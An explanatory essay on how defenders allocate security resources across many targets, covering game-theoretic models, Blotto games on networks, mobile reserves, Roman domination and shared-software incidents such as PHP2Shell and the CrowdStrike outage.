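In *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), the defender knows what it would lose at each target but has only probabilities for how much the attacker values each one. The attacker knows each target's chance of being breached and strikes where that chance multiplied by the target's value to the attacker is highest. Protecting one target therefore makes an attack on the others more likely.

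A target can even be "too secure", as Bier (2005), in an earlier summary also called *Choosing What to Protect*, puts it. Suppose a minor target would cost the defender 10 and a major one would cost 100. The breach chance at the major target is 50%, and the defender can't reduce it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the probability of an attack on each target is proportional to its breach chance. (This is the case if the attacker's two values are independent draws from the same exponential distribution.)

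| Breach chance at the minor target | Probability that the attacker strikes the major target | Defender's expected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 50.0 |
| 10% | 83% | 41.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 27.5 |
| 100% | 33% | 23.3 |

The defender does best by leaving the minor target undefended, even if protecting it would be free. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks could therefore be a sign of a successful defence. There is some historical evidence that protecting some targets shifts attacks to others. As governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists turned more to businesses and private individuals.

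The example assumes that the attacker always strikes somewhere. If attacking has a downside, such as the risk of retaliation, better protection may deter the attacker altogether. Bier and her co-authors find that a larger downside can either raise or lower the best level of defence. When the downside is small, increasing it makes defence more worthwhile, because the two together can deter the attacker. When it is already very large, attacks are so unlikely that the defender would rarely benefit from more protection.

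Uncertainty is also a reason to spread resources more widely. Bier criticises earlier models for advising defenders to concentrate on the few targets that look most attractive, since defenders may be wrong about which targets those are. Better information can reduce the need to hedge. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, ask experts to rank targets and infer from the rankings how much weight attackers probably give to each of a target's features.

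### When there are too many targets to protect

Bier also considers a defender who must decide how much to spend on many identical targets without knowing which ones an attacker will prefer. As the number of targets grows, the best amount to spend on them falls to zero.

The earlier breach formula shows why. Suppose the attacker will strike one of n targets, each of which would cost the defender 100. Spending x on every target costs nx and reduces the expected loss to $100e^{-x}$. The total is lowest when

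$$x=\ln\frac{100}{n},$$

as long as n is below 100. With ten targets, the defender spends 2.3 on each, or 23 in all, and has an expected loss of 10. With fifty, it spends 35 in all and has an expected loss of 50. With a hundred or more, it spends nothing, because a unit of protection at every target would cost more than it saves.

This defender could stop most attacks but chooses not to pay for the protection. The threshold of a hundred comes from comparing the cost of protection with the damage from an attack, so it can't be used to infer the resource ratio R. If the attacker were expected to strike ten times, the threshold would rise to about a thousand.

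Bier argues that a defender in this position may do better to make attacks more costly for the attacker than to strengthen individual targets. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses another option, spending some of the budget on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed.

Separate owners tend to spend too much on protection that moves attacks elsewhere. Each owner benefits if an attacker chooses a neighbour instead, and the neighbours respond by adding protection too. Bier describes a hypothetical technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those with more than a hundred storeys. If terrorists switched to buildings with 99, the owners of the tallest buildings would be safer but the public would gain little. A single defender of all the buildings would take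 the displaced attacks into account and spend less.

### How governments divide security grants

The United States has funded counterterrorism partly by risk and partly by political formula. According to Bier, an early rule guaranteed each state 0.75% of the federal money for state preparedness grants, so about 40% of the money was divided equally, regardless of size or risk. Some states did the same with their counties. California gave each county a base amount of $5,000. In Washington State, an official in a rural county complained that the county had received equipment it wouldn't use, when Seattle needed it more.

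Congress meant a separate programme, the Urban Area Security Initiative, to direct money to the largest and highest-risk cities. Within about a year, the list had grown from seven cities to 80, including several with fewer than half a million people. Bier points to lobbying and the influence of small states in Congress as reasons. She also cites the argument that some payments to low-risk states may be needed to win political support for protecting the high-risk ones.

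The urban programme is now more selective. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program (HSGP)* assigns it $584 million of the $1.064 billion total. The grants website OpenGrants reports that the money goes to 44 urban areas, chosen by a risk analysis of the 100 most populous metropolitan areas. Every state and territory still receives money from a separate $394 million fund, which has minimum allocations set by law.

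Leaving 56 of the 100 areas out of the urban programme looks somewhat like the equalising rule, while the minimums for every state look more like a hedge against unknown priorities. To judge whether the division is good, we would also need estimates of what attackers want and of how much each dollar reduces the chance of a breach in each city. The grants also pay for emergency equipment that is useful after a flood or an earthquake, a benefit the attack models leave out.

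Some recent funding decisions have little to do with target values or breach chances. FEMA is withholding 20% of the 2026 money from states and some cities until they show that they meet federal election requirements, such as using hand-marked paper ballots, according to Smart Cities Dive. In a lawsuit, 25 states allege that the government is using security and disaster grants to pressure them over elections and immigration (CBS News, *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding*, 2026). Figueroa Hernandez (2026) reports in *Democrats push Trump to release NYS counterterror funds* that New York was due to receive $187 million in federal funding over the past year but had received only $100 million by September.

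### Computing an allocation when no formula exists

The formulas for simultaneous allocations require many targets of each value, or budgets that need to be met only on average. When neither condition is met, a defender can divide its resources into whole units and have a computer find an equilibrium. This is difficult because there are so many possible allocations, about 4.3 trillion for 100 units and ten targets.

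In 2016, Ahmadinejad and colleagues presented the first polynomial-time method, whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of targets and units. The method uses the probability of placing each possible number of units at each target. For ten targets and 100 units, that means 1,010 probabilities instead of trillions. Some mixture of allocations, each within the budget, must be able to produce those probabilities. A routine checks each proposed set of probabilities and, if no such mixture exists, finds a condition that the set violates.

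The routine uses a general technique called the ellipsoid method, which is too slow for large games, as Kaźmierowski (2025) explains in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*. In 2023, Behnezhad and colleagues published a much faster method that represents an allocation as a path through a network. The path passes the targets one by one, and its position after each target records how many units the player has used. A mixed strategy then becomes a flow divided among the paths. For ten targets and 100 units, the network has about 41,000 links, few enough for standard optimisation software. The targets can have any values, as long as one player's gain at each target is the other's loss.

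Kaźmierowski extends the method to players who pay for the units they use. Adding the opponent's costs to each player's score makes each side's gain the other's loss again. This doesn't change anyone's best choice, because players can't control what their opponents spend. An extra, imaginary target then holds the units that each player leaves unspent, so the faster method applies without further changes.

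These methods don't extend to games with many players who have different priorities. In September 2026, Bichler and Ghosh proved in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* that finding even an approximate equilibrium is then PPAD-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for finding equilibria in two-player games in general. Researchers have sought such a method for decades without success. The result holds even if every player has only three units, so the difficulty doesn't depend on large budgets.

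The proof relies on both a growing number of players and values that differ between them, so it doesn't show that adding a third player is enough to make the game hard. If every player has one unit and tied players share the prize equally, an equilibrium in fixed allocations is easy to find. The case of two units each is still open. With unequal rules for ties, the problem is hard even when every player has one unit and the same values.

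A defender facing many attackers can still compute a safe plan by treating them as a single attacker who has their combined budgets and wants to do as much damage as possible. That is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the fast methods work. Separate attackers can't do more damage on average than the combined one, but the plan may be too cautious because they will sometimes waste forces by striking the same target.

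## Can mobile reserves replace a guard at every target?

A mobile reserve can replace separate guards if it can see where an attack is going and get there before any harm is done. In an auction contest, the defender then needs only as many resources as the attacker, however many targets there are. If the defender has to commit first and the attacker can still reach any target, mobility doesn't reduce the resources required, and the defender still needs R = n to be certain of holding every target.

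Suppose an attacker with 90 units threatens ten sites. Guarding every site against the whole force would take 900 units, but a mobile reserve of 90 is enough if it always arrives in time, because it goes wherever the attacker goes. If the attacker sends 50 units to one site and 40 to another, the reserve splits the same way.

Most real reserves can reach some targets in time but not others. If a reserve can reach k targets, the defender can divide the n targets into groups of k and keep a reserve as large as the attacker's whole force in each group. This takes

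$$R=\frac{n}{k}.$$

With 100 sites and 20 within reach of each station, the defender needs five stations and five times the attacker's resources.

A reserve's reach depends on how long the attacker needs to do harm. If a fence and a locked door hold up an intruder for ten minutes, and the alarm takes two minutes to reach the station, the reserve has eight minutes to travel. A second door that adds another eight minutes doubles the distance the reserve can cover. On open ground, that means four times the area, or about 80 sites instead of 20. Two stations could then cover all 100.

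New sites raise the required ratio only if they are outside the area that a station already covers. If k stays the same, R still rises in proportion to n.

### A Blotto game with movement

In the ordinary Colonel Blotto game, players can place their forces anywhere instantly. Shishika, Guan and colleagues (*Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game*, 2021) instead put the two sides on a network of points, where forces can move along only one link per turn. They motivate the game with a valuable site that has several entrances. This is a weakest-link defence, because the attacker wins by outnumbering the defender at any one entrance.

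The attacker chooses its starting position, and the defender sees it before placing its own forces. On each later turn the defender moves first, and the attacker sees the new positions before moving. Shishika and colleagues describe this order as the worst case for the defender, since in a real conflict both sides may move at once.

In this game, the defender needs more units than the attacker only because it moves first. If it moved second, it could start with one unit beside each attacking unit and copy every move, so it would need only R = 1 on any network.

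In a later paper, *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* (2023), Guan, Shishika and colleagues define the critical resource ratio as the smallest ratio of defender to attacker resources that guarantees the defender can hold every target on a given network. They compute it by working backwards from all the positions that are safe for one turn, keeping only those from which the defender can reach another safe position whatever the attacker does. They repeat this until no positions drop out. The remaining positions that need the fewest defender resources give the ratio for an indefinite defence.

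A defender who expects relief may need a smaller force. On one network of six points, a defender with 3.5 times the attacker's forces can hold out for two turns, but needs four times the attacker's forces to hold out indefinitely.

### How many guards can one attacker tie up?

Suppose the attacker gathers all its forces at one point, from which it can reach d targets in one step, including the target it already occupies if its forces can stay there. The defender needs to match the whole attacking force at each of these d targets, because otherwise the attacker will see a target with too few defenders and attack it. The critical resource ratio is therefore at least the largest number of targets within one step of any single point.

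On some networks, this is also enough. Guan and colleagues give the example of a one-way ring on which forces can stay where they are or move one step forward. The defender keeps one group level with the attacker and another one step ahead, and when the attacker advances, both groups advance too. This takes R = 2 on any ring with three or more targets. If forces can move both ways, the defender also needs a group one step behind the attacker, so R rises to 3.

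Mobility doesn't reduce the resources a defender needs on a network where every target is one step from every other. The attacker can reach all n targets from anywhere, so the critical resource ratio is at least n. A ratio of n is also enough to garrison every target, so the critical ratio is exactly n. The defender's forces can move as far as the attacker's, but they have to move before the attacker chooses where to go. A single hub linked to every other target causes the same problem, because the attacker can wait there.

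A defender needs these ratios to be certain of stopping every attack. If both sides moved at once, an attacker facing a smaller force would have to guess where the gap was. But in this game the attacker loses nothing by guessing wrong, so it can keep trying. With ten fully linked targets and R = 9, a defender who picks one target at random to leave empty each turn has a 10% chance of a breach per turn and only about a 12% chance of surviving 20 turns.

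The defender may need even more if its forces have to keep moving, as patrol aircraft do. It can protect a target by sending groups around the shortest loop that passes through it. If the loop takes four turns, four evenly spaced groups, each as large as the attacker's whole force, ensure that one is always at the target. Adding up the length of each target's shortest loop gives an upper bound on the critical resource ratio, provided that every point is reachable from every other. The bound is often too high because one patrol can protect several targets. If forces can stay put everywhere, each loop has length one and the bound is n.

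### Why splitting up doesn't help the attacker

Guan and colleagues prove that an attacker gains nothing in this game by dividing its forces. If the defender has enough resources to stop a single concentrated force, it can also stop any number of smaller ones.

The defender assigns a team to each attacking group, in proportion to the group's size. Suppose R = 2 is enough against a concentrated force, and an attacker with 90 units splits them into groups of 60 and 30. The defender sends 120 of its 180 units after the first group and 60 after the second. If the group of 60 splits in half, its team does too, and when two attacking groups merge, so do their teams. The merged team is still safe because, against an attacker at a given point, any weighted average of two safe allocations is also safe.

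The teams always add up to 180 units, so the defender never needs extra resources. The argument assumes that the defender can divide its forces as finely as the attacker can.

### One extra link can change everything

Adding links gives the attacker more choices, but also gives the defender's forces more ways to get into position. Guan and colleagues use a network of five points to show that the net effect can be hard to predict. Forces can stay where they are only in the last case.

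| Network | Critical resource ratio |
|---|---:|
| One-way ring | 1 |
| Ring with a return link from point 5 to point 4 | 5 |
| The same, plus a return link from point 4 to point 3 | 4 |
| Ring with the first return link only, where forces can also wait at point 3 | 3 |

On the one-way ring, the attacker has only one move, so the defender needs only one group, placed a step ahead. The first return link lets the attacker go back and forth between points 4 and 5, returning every two turns. A defending group that goes the long way round takes five turns to return, so it arrives out of step with the attacker and has nowhere to wait. Five groups, one at each point and all circling together, are always enough, and Guan and colleagues calculated that fewer are not. If forces can wait at point 3, a group can get back in step, and three groups are enough.

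The simple lower bound is only 2 for the last three networks, because no point in them has more than two possible next steps. The true ratios are 5, 4 and 3.

Guan and colleagues also tested their method with small robots. On a network with five targets and two other points where attackers could appear, they calculated a critical resource ratio of four. Eight defending robots held off two attackers, but when the researchers removed one defender, the attackers broke through. Fixed garrisons would have needed ten robots, only two more than the mobile defense. In a building with six rooms to protect, four mobile robots could hold off one attacker, while fixed garrisons would have needed six.

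### Constantine's four armies

An older puzzle is about what a defender can save if it moves after seeing the attack. According to *Hitting the Romans* (2023), mathematical study of the puzzle began with an article by Fredricksen and Arquilla. ReVelle and Rosing presented the puzzle in 2000 as a classical problem in military strategy.

*Protecting a Graph with Mobile Guards* (Klostermeyer and Mynhardt, 2014) describes how the Roman Empire of the fourth century had only four field armies to defend eight regions: Britain, Gaul, Iberia, Rome, North Africa, Constantinople, Egypt and Asia Minor. Each army was strong enough to secure one region. An army could move to a neighbouring region only if another army stayed in the region it left.

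The Emperor Constantine put two armies in Rome and two in Constantinople. They could reach every region in one move except Britain, which took four. One army had to go from Constantinople to Rome, then two from Rome to Gaul, and then one of those two to Britain.

*Roman Census* (Abu-Khzam, Fernau and Mann, 2022) shows that a different arrangement covers all eight regions. Two armies in Rome cover Rome and its five neighbours, and Britain and Asia Minor have one army each. The empire needs four armies instead of the eight it would need to garrison every region.

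This arrangement works for only one attack. Once an army leaves Rome for Gaul, no region has two armies, so no army can move again and four regions are left undefended. Constantine's arrangement left Britain exposed from the start, but after a first attack in the west it still had two armies in Constantinople. Which is better depends on whether the emperor fears a single attack on Britain more than two wars at once.

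Mathematicians call the general problem Roman domination. Each region must either have an army or be next to a region with two. On a network with a hub, two armies at the hub can answer an attack on any one of its neighbours, even if the hub has a thousand of them. In the game with an attacker who moves last, the defender would have to garrison every target on the same network.

The history behind the puzzle is doubtful. It relies on Edward Luttwak's *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire*, and Kagan's *Redefining Roman Grand Strategy* (2006) says ancient historians have shown that book's account to be inaccurate. Elton's *The Late Roman Army* does describe a formal division between mobile field armies and border troops, but that doesn't mean an emperor ever chose his positions by the puzzle's rule.

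### An endless series of attacks

A reserve that can answer one attack may be in the wrong place for the next. To study this, mathematicians consider an endless series of attacks that come one at a time and can hit any target. In the simplest version, one guard moves to the attacked target from a neighbouring one and stays there until it has to respond to another attack. Unlike the Roman armies, the guard can move even if that leaves its old target unguarded.

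Guards who can answer one attack may be unable to answer the next. In a ring of five targets, two guards can cover every target at first if one unguarded target lies between them on one side and two on the other. But if that single target is attacked, the guard who answers ends up next to the other guard, and neither can reach the target on the far side of the ring. Three guards are enough to defend the ring indefinitely.

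If every target links directly to every other, one guard is enough, because it can go straight to each attack. So if a defender can divide the targets into fully linked groups, it needs at most one guard per group. Mathematicians had conjectured a partial converse. If the smallest number of guards that can cover a network once can also hold it forever, then the network should divide into that many fully linked groups.

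*A Counterexample to an Eternal Domination Conjecture* (Adamczewski and Klostermeyer, 2026) disproved this with a network of 243 points found by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Three guards can defend the network forever. A computer program checked all 1,987,821 ways for three guards to cover it and found that, whichever point the attacker chooses, one guard can move there and the three still cover everything. But no fully linked group in the network has more than 45 points, so dividing the network into such groups would take at least six.

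Each point in this network links to 220 others. Under the rules of Shishika and colleagues' game, where the attacker moves last, its defender would therefore need at least 220 times the attacker's forces. But if attacks come one at a time and the defender can respond before an attack does any harm, three guards are enough.

### Sharing a reserve against random trouble

Most reserves deal with accidents as well as attacks, and accidents rarely happen everywhere at once. Suppose a company runs 100 water plants, and each has a 1% chance of needing an emergency crew on any given day, independently of the others. A crew can reach any plant in time, but the job takes the rest of the day. On average, one plant a day needs help. Five shared crews would be enough on all but about one day in 2,000, while stationing a crew at every plant would take 100.

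The table shows how many crews the company needs if it wants to have enough on at least 99.9% of days.

| Plants | Crews if each plant has its own | Crews in a shared reserve |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 21 |

The average number of calls grows in proportion to the number of plants, but the margin of crews needed above that average grows only with roughly its square root. Larger pools therefore need fewer crews per plant, although never fewer than the average of one per hundred. The calculation assumes that emergencies are independent. A storm that damages thirty plants in one night would overwhelm a reserve of five crews, even if such storms are rare.

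### Simultaneous attacks and feints

An attacker can deliberately cause the equivalent of that storm. Suppose saboteurs can attack an average of one plant a day. Five crews will almost always be enough if the attacks come at random times. But if the saboteurs hold back for a month and then attack 30 plants at once, the crews can't respond to 25 of them. The defender therefore has to size its reserve for the largest attack the saboteurs could make at once, rather than for the average.

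That may still be far fewer crews than plants. A reserve as large as the attacker's whole force can meet a simultaneous attack if it can divide the way the attacker does. But some teams can't split up. If one saboteur can disable a plant and the smallest useful emergency crew has four people, five saboteurs at five plants require twenty defenders. The defender needs R = 4 even though all its crews arrive in time.

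Feints, which look like attacks and draw the defender's forces away with little effort from the attacker, make the problem worse. Suppose saboteurs attack five plants and set off false alarms at 45 others. If the company can't tell the real attacks from the false alarms, its five crews go to five of the fifty plants at random. Each real attack has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a crew, so on average 4.5 of the five succeed. To be sure of meeting every real attack, the company needs fifty crews. If saboteurs can easily set off false alarms at every plant, the company needs a crew for each one, which is what the shared reserve was supposed to avoid.

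An attacker can also use a feint to draw the reserve away before the real attack. The Roman rule that one army must stay behind gives some protection, since an army that answers a false alarm never leaves its own region empty. But the rule doesn't protect the other neighbouring regions that were relying on that pair of armies.

The obvious remedy for false alarms is to check each alarm before sending a crew. A camera might expose most of the false ones within a minute, but the check leaves the crew less time to travel, so each crew can protect fewer plants. Guards at the plants can help by identifying real attacks and slowing them down until the reserve arrives.

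### What can move in computer defence

Spare computing capacity is close to an ideal reserve. Suppose a company hosts a thousand websites and an attacker tries to overload one of them with traffic. If the company can redirect its spare servers quickly enough, it needs only enough capacity to absorb the attacker's largest flood once, rather than separately for each site. Splitting the flood among many sites doesn't help the attacker much if the company can divide its spare capacity in the same way.

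Analysts can also switch from one network to another within minutes, although they need longer to understand an unfamiliar one. Feints can waste analysts' attention more easily than server capacity. An attacker may need almost no effort to trigger a false alarm that takes an analyst an hour to investigate. AI systems that investigate alarms in seconds could reduce this disadvantage, provided that attackers can't produce convincing false alarms even faster.

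An intruder in a company's network moves from machine to machine along the network's connections, while the defenders may be able to turn their attention to any machine at once. Guan and colleagues note that their analysis extends to players with different links. A defender who can reach any point in one step needs to cover only the targets that the attacker could reach next, so the lower bound is exact. If any of 1,000 machines can connect to any other, the critical resource ratio is 1,000. If the company limits each machine to connecting with nine others, the ratio falls to 10, counting the machine where the intruder already is. The defender still has to know where the intruder is, which is often the hardest part.

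Installing fixes is much slower. The company may have to test a fix first, and some machines can restart only during a planned shutdown. If an attack takes an hour and a fix takes a week to install, the fix has to be in place beforehand, like a garrison. Disconnecting a threatened machine is quicker and can give the company time to install the fix, but users lose the machine's services in the meantime.

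Physical repairs may be even slower. A large power transformer can take more than a year to build, so a grid operator that loses one needs an existing spare. Several operators can share spares against accidental failures, as the water plants share crews, if their transformers are interchangeable. But an attacker who destroys several transformers at once can use up all the spares, and the operators then can't replace them in time for the next attack.

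## What happens when one defence or one exploit covers many targets?

When targets share a component, the advantage in resources a defender needs depends on the number of independent weaknesses, which can be far smaller than the number of targets. If a defender can fix a thousand websites with one change, it needs no more resources than it would for a single site. But if one exploit opens all thousand and each site needs its own repair, the attacker can take almost all of them, even if the defender has several times the attacker's resources.

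### A thousand sites with one component

Suppose a thousand websites run the same program. A flaw in the program gives the attacker a shared exploit, a single method of attack that works against many targets because they share a component or weakness. The attacker pays to develop it once and can then use it against every site at almost no extra cost.

In an auction contest, an attacker with 100 units normally has to divide them among the sites. With a shared exploit, all 100 units count at every site. Units spent on a shared defence also count at every site. The table shows the four combinations of shared or separate exploits and defences.

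| Defence | Attack | R needed to lose nothing | Average share lost at R = 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Separate | Separate | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| Shared | Separate | 1 | 0 |
| Separate | Shared | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| Shared | Shared | 1 | 0 |

In the third case, a defender with 400 units can match the exploit at only four sites and loses the other 996. In the fourth, the thousand sites are effectively a single target. This helps a defender who is at least as strong as the attacker, but a slightly weaker defender loses every site. With separate defences and separate attacks, the slightly weaker defender would still hold nearly half of the sites on average.

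Real websites depend on several programs. If a thousand sites use the same 20 programs, and a flaw in any one program lets an attacker into a site, there are 20 weaknesses to defend. A defender who can fix each program once for all the sites needs R = 20. Another site built from the same programs doesn't raise that number unless it has a weakness of its own, such as an administrator with a bad password.

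### A guard at each target or a common barrier?

Overarching protection is a defence that covers all the targets together, such as a fix to a shared program or border control. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, model how a defender facing both attacks and natural disasters should divide its budget between overarching protection and hardening individual targets.

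The barrier may be less effective per unit, perhaps because a border is long. Suppose each unit spent on it does as much as c units at a single target. In an auction contest, a defender who wants to rule out any loss needs n times the attacker's total to guard the targets, or 1/c times the attacker's total to hold the barrier. The barrier is therefore cheaper if

$$c>\frac{1}{n}.$$

If c is 0.1, for example, the barrier takes ten times the attacker's total. That is twice what it takes to guard five targets, but only a tenth of what it takes to guard a hundred.

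If all the targets are equally valuable, the same condition applies in the earlier model, where the attacker sees the defences and strikes once. When values differ, n should be the number of targets worth defending. In the example with 3 units and targets worth 100, 50, 10 and 1, the defender protected only the top two, so a barrier is worth having if c is more than one-half. If c is 0.6, the defender should leave 0.69 units at the most valuable target and put the other 2.31 into the barrier. The attacker's best expected gain then falls from 15.8 to 12.5. The barrier also cuts the chance of a breach at the two previously unguarded targets from 100% to 25%.

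In *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks*, Levitin and Hausken (2012) study an attacker who must break the common barrier and then destroy either one element of a series system (a weakest-link defence) or every element of a parallel system (a best-shot defence). The barrier is less useful in the parallel system because the defender can be certain of success by fully guarding a single element. It therefore saves money only if c is above 1, however many elements there are.

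Luck in each contest makes the barrier more attractive to a weakest-link defender. In a lottery contest with c = 1, a defender who puts everything into the barrier faces a breach probability of at most 1/(R + 1). Reducing it to 5% takes R = 19 for any number of targets, while guarding ten essential targets separately takes R = 195 and guarding a hundred takes R of about 1,950.

Combining a barrier with guards can work better than either alone. Levitin and Hausken prove that if only the ratio of forces matters, then in an equilibrium with fixed allocations both sides put the same proportion of their budgets into the barrier. With ten essential targets and R = 10, that proportion is about three-fifths. The breach probability is then 5.6%, compared with 9.1% for a barrier alone and 61% for guards alone. With many more targets, adding guards to the barrier gives almost no extra protection.

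When losses add up, a barrier may not reduce the average loss. Suppose ten targets are equally valuable, R is 4, and a lottery contest decides each fight. With separate guards, the defender loses two targets on average. If the defender puts everything into a barrier, it has a 20% chance of losing all ten, so the average loss is also two. But with separate guards, the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten million.

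Costs can also differ between targets. Hausken (2019), in *Special versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets*, lets both the attacker and the defender choose between special effort, aimed at one asset, and general effort, which covers both. A player combines the two when special effort on one asset costs less than special effort on the other and less than general effort. Levitin, Hausken and Dai (2013), in *Individual vs. overarching protection for minimizing the expected damage*, consider systems such as a group of generators, where the damage depends on how much demand goes unmet. Spare capacity also helps these systems, because the first few losses may cause no shortage.

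All these results assume the attacker has to cross the barrier. If one attack in twenty comes from an insider, a barrier alone can't bring the chance that an attack succeeds below 5%. The defender still needs some protection at the targets, ideally one that doesn't fail for the same reason as the barrier.

### Uniform or diverse systems

An organisation with a thousand sites can run the same program everywhere or several different ones. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a working exploit for each program, independently of the others, and each program runs the same number of sites.

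| Number of programs | Average sites lost | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 65% | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 100 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The average loss is the same in every row, so the best choice depends on what the organisation most needs to avoid. If every site holds a copy of the same secret, one breach is as bad as a thousand, and a single program is safest. If the sites are backups for one another, many programs are safer. Most organisations are probably closer to the second case, because a hundred failures spread over several years are much easier to repair than a thousand in one afternoon.

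The table assumes that each of ten programs is as secure as a single program would be, which requires a larger checking budget. Suppose an unchecked program is certain to have a flaw the attacker can use, and each unit of checking removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A budget of 2.3 units reduces the risk for one program to 10%. Dividing the same budget equally among ten programs leaves each with a 79% risk and raises the average loss from 100 sites to 794. The chance of losing all thousand sites is still 10%, because 0.794 to the tenth power is 0.1.

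That calculation assumes the attacker can try all ten programs at full strength. If the attacker, like the defender, has to divide a fixed effort among them, and only the ratio of the two sides' efforts matters, the risk for each program stays at 10% and the table is right. Diversity therefore helps most when each new exploit takes the attacker a lot of effort, and AI tools that make exploits easier to develop make it less useful.

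In the best-known warning about uniform software, a group of security experts argued in 2003 that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had created a "monoculture" (Healey, 2021, *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*). The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. In simulations that Healey cites, failures became far more likely to spread from machine to machine once 43% of machines shared an exploitable flaw. The exact figure probably depends on how the simulated machines were connected. The threshold applies to attacks that spread by themselves, not to an attacker who can reach every machine directly.

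### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team couldn't agree on a repair that wouldn't disrupt other software, and the work stalled repeatedly. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit under an OpenAI programme, and twelve days later it reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day.

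Calif had developed its attack with help from AI, as Whittaker (2026) describes in *PHP had a rough week for security*. The maintainers then had ten weeks to prepare a fix and get it to the largest web hosts before announcing it. Supplying those hosts first was an efficient use of a small head start, since one host can protect a great many sites. But news of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the target date for the release, and the project published the fixes the next day. Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, according to *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a report by the security company Reput.io. Amazon couldn't tell whether the attacker had learned of the flaws from a leak.

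Small differences between PHP installations may once have given defenders more protection, because attackers had to adapt an exploit to each build of PHP. The security firm Wiz found that with AI, adapting exploits was "no longer a barrier", according to *Reputation Radar #17*.

Installing the fix was much slower than releasing it. The security company Qualys found that its users had patched only 199,000 of about 156 million installations within 12 hours, or 0.13%. Qualys counted only installations it could see, so the share for the whole web may have been different. According to *Qualys offers free help after PHP2Shell flaw disclosure* (Sugue, 2026), more than 70% of the installations might never get a fix, mainly because they run versions the project no longer supports.

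Some operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Those with a list of their systems could act much faster. In *php2shell*, a post that also promotes an inventory tool, Deniz (2026) describes updating more than 300 websites in 24 hours.

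Despite all this, there was still no sign of the feared mass compromise by late October, although Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity by attackers soon after the release. The known damage was more limited. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

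By December, people were asking whether the industry had overreacted. Irei (2026) takes up this question in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The low damage is weak evidence that it had. Whittaker attributes the low damage partly to early fixes at large hosts and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The security analyst Sanabria found in late October that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the slow installation of fixes could have led to much more damage.

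Whittaker describes shared software like PHP as "massively underfunded", since companies can use it without paying. By the 1/n rule, a sum spent on checking PHP could do more good than the same sum divided among thousands of separate sites, even if each dollar did much less at PHP than at a single site. But each site's owner gets only a tiny part of that benefit, so they have little reason to pay for it.

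### When the shared defence fails

A shared defence can do as much damage as a shared exploit. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to software that watches for intruders. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

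Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was wide because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals that other people depend on. The share of installations that fail can therefore understate the harm. It can also overstate the harm when most installations are hard to exploit.

The obvious precaution is to send an update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, it might have disabled 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. But this delays the update for everyone else, which matters when attackers already know about the flaw it fixes. Suppose one update in a thousand would disable every machine. Releasing updates to everyone at once then disables an average of 0.1% of the machines per update. Waiting a day to test each update is better if attackers would take fewer than 0.1% of the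 machines in that time. They usually would take fewer during the wait for a routine update, but they might not during the wait for an emergency fix like PHP's. An organisation that can't survive losing every machine at once may prefer to wait even if it loses more machines on average.

Shared defences can also be incomplete. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, invited the public to get a PHP2Shell attack past its filter, and Deniz reports that someone succeeded. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which was left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Every site that had relied on the first fix had the same gap.

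### Defences that reach everyone

Healey argues that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole because they can spread the cost of one attack over many victims. A single intrusion into the software company SolarWinds directly affected 18,000 companies. Defenders can't keep up by protecting one organisation at a time, so Healey wants governments to favour "one-to-multiple" defences, in which each dollar spent stops thousands or millions of attacks. Examples include end-to-end encryption and Windows Update, which lets one company repair a flaw for all its users.

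The main objection is that a fix helps only where someone installs it. Healey recognises this with log4j, a widely used piece of software in which researchers found a serious flaw in 2021. Well-resourced organisations might find and patch every copy, but many of their customers and suppliers would not. Healey also cites research showing that attackers have the advantage before a patch exists, defenders gain ground when it comes out, and attackers regain the advantage once the initial patching effort fades.

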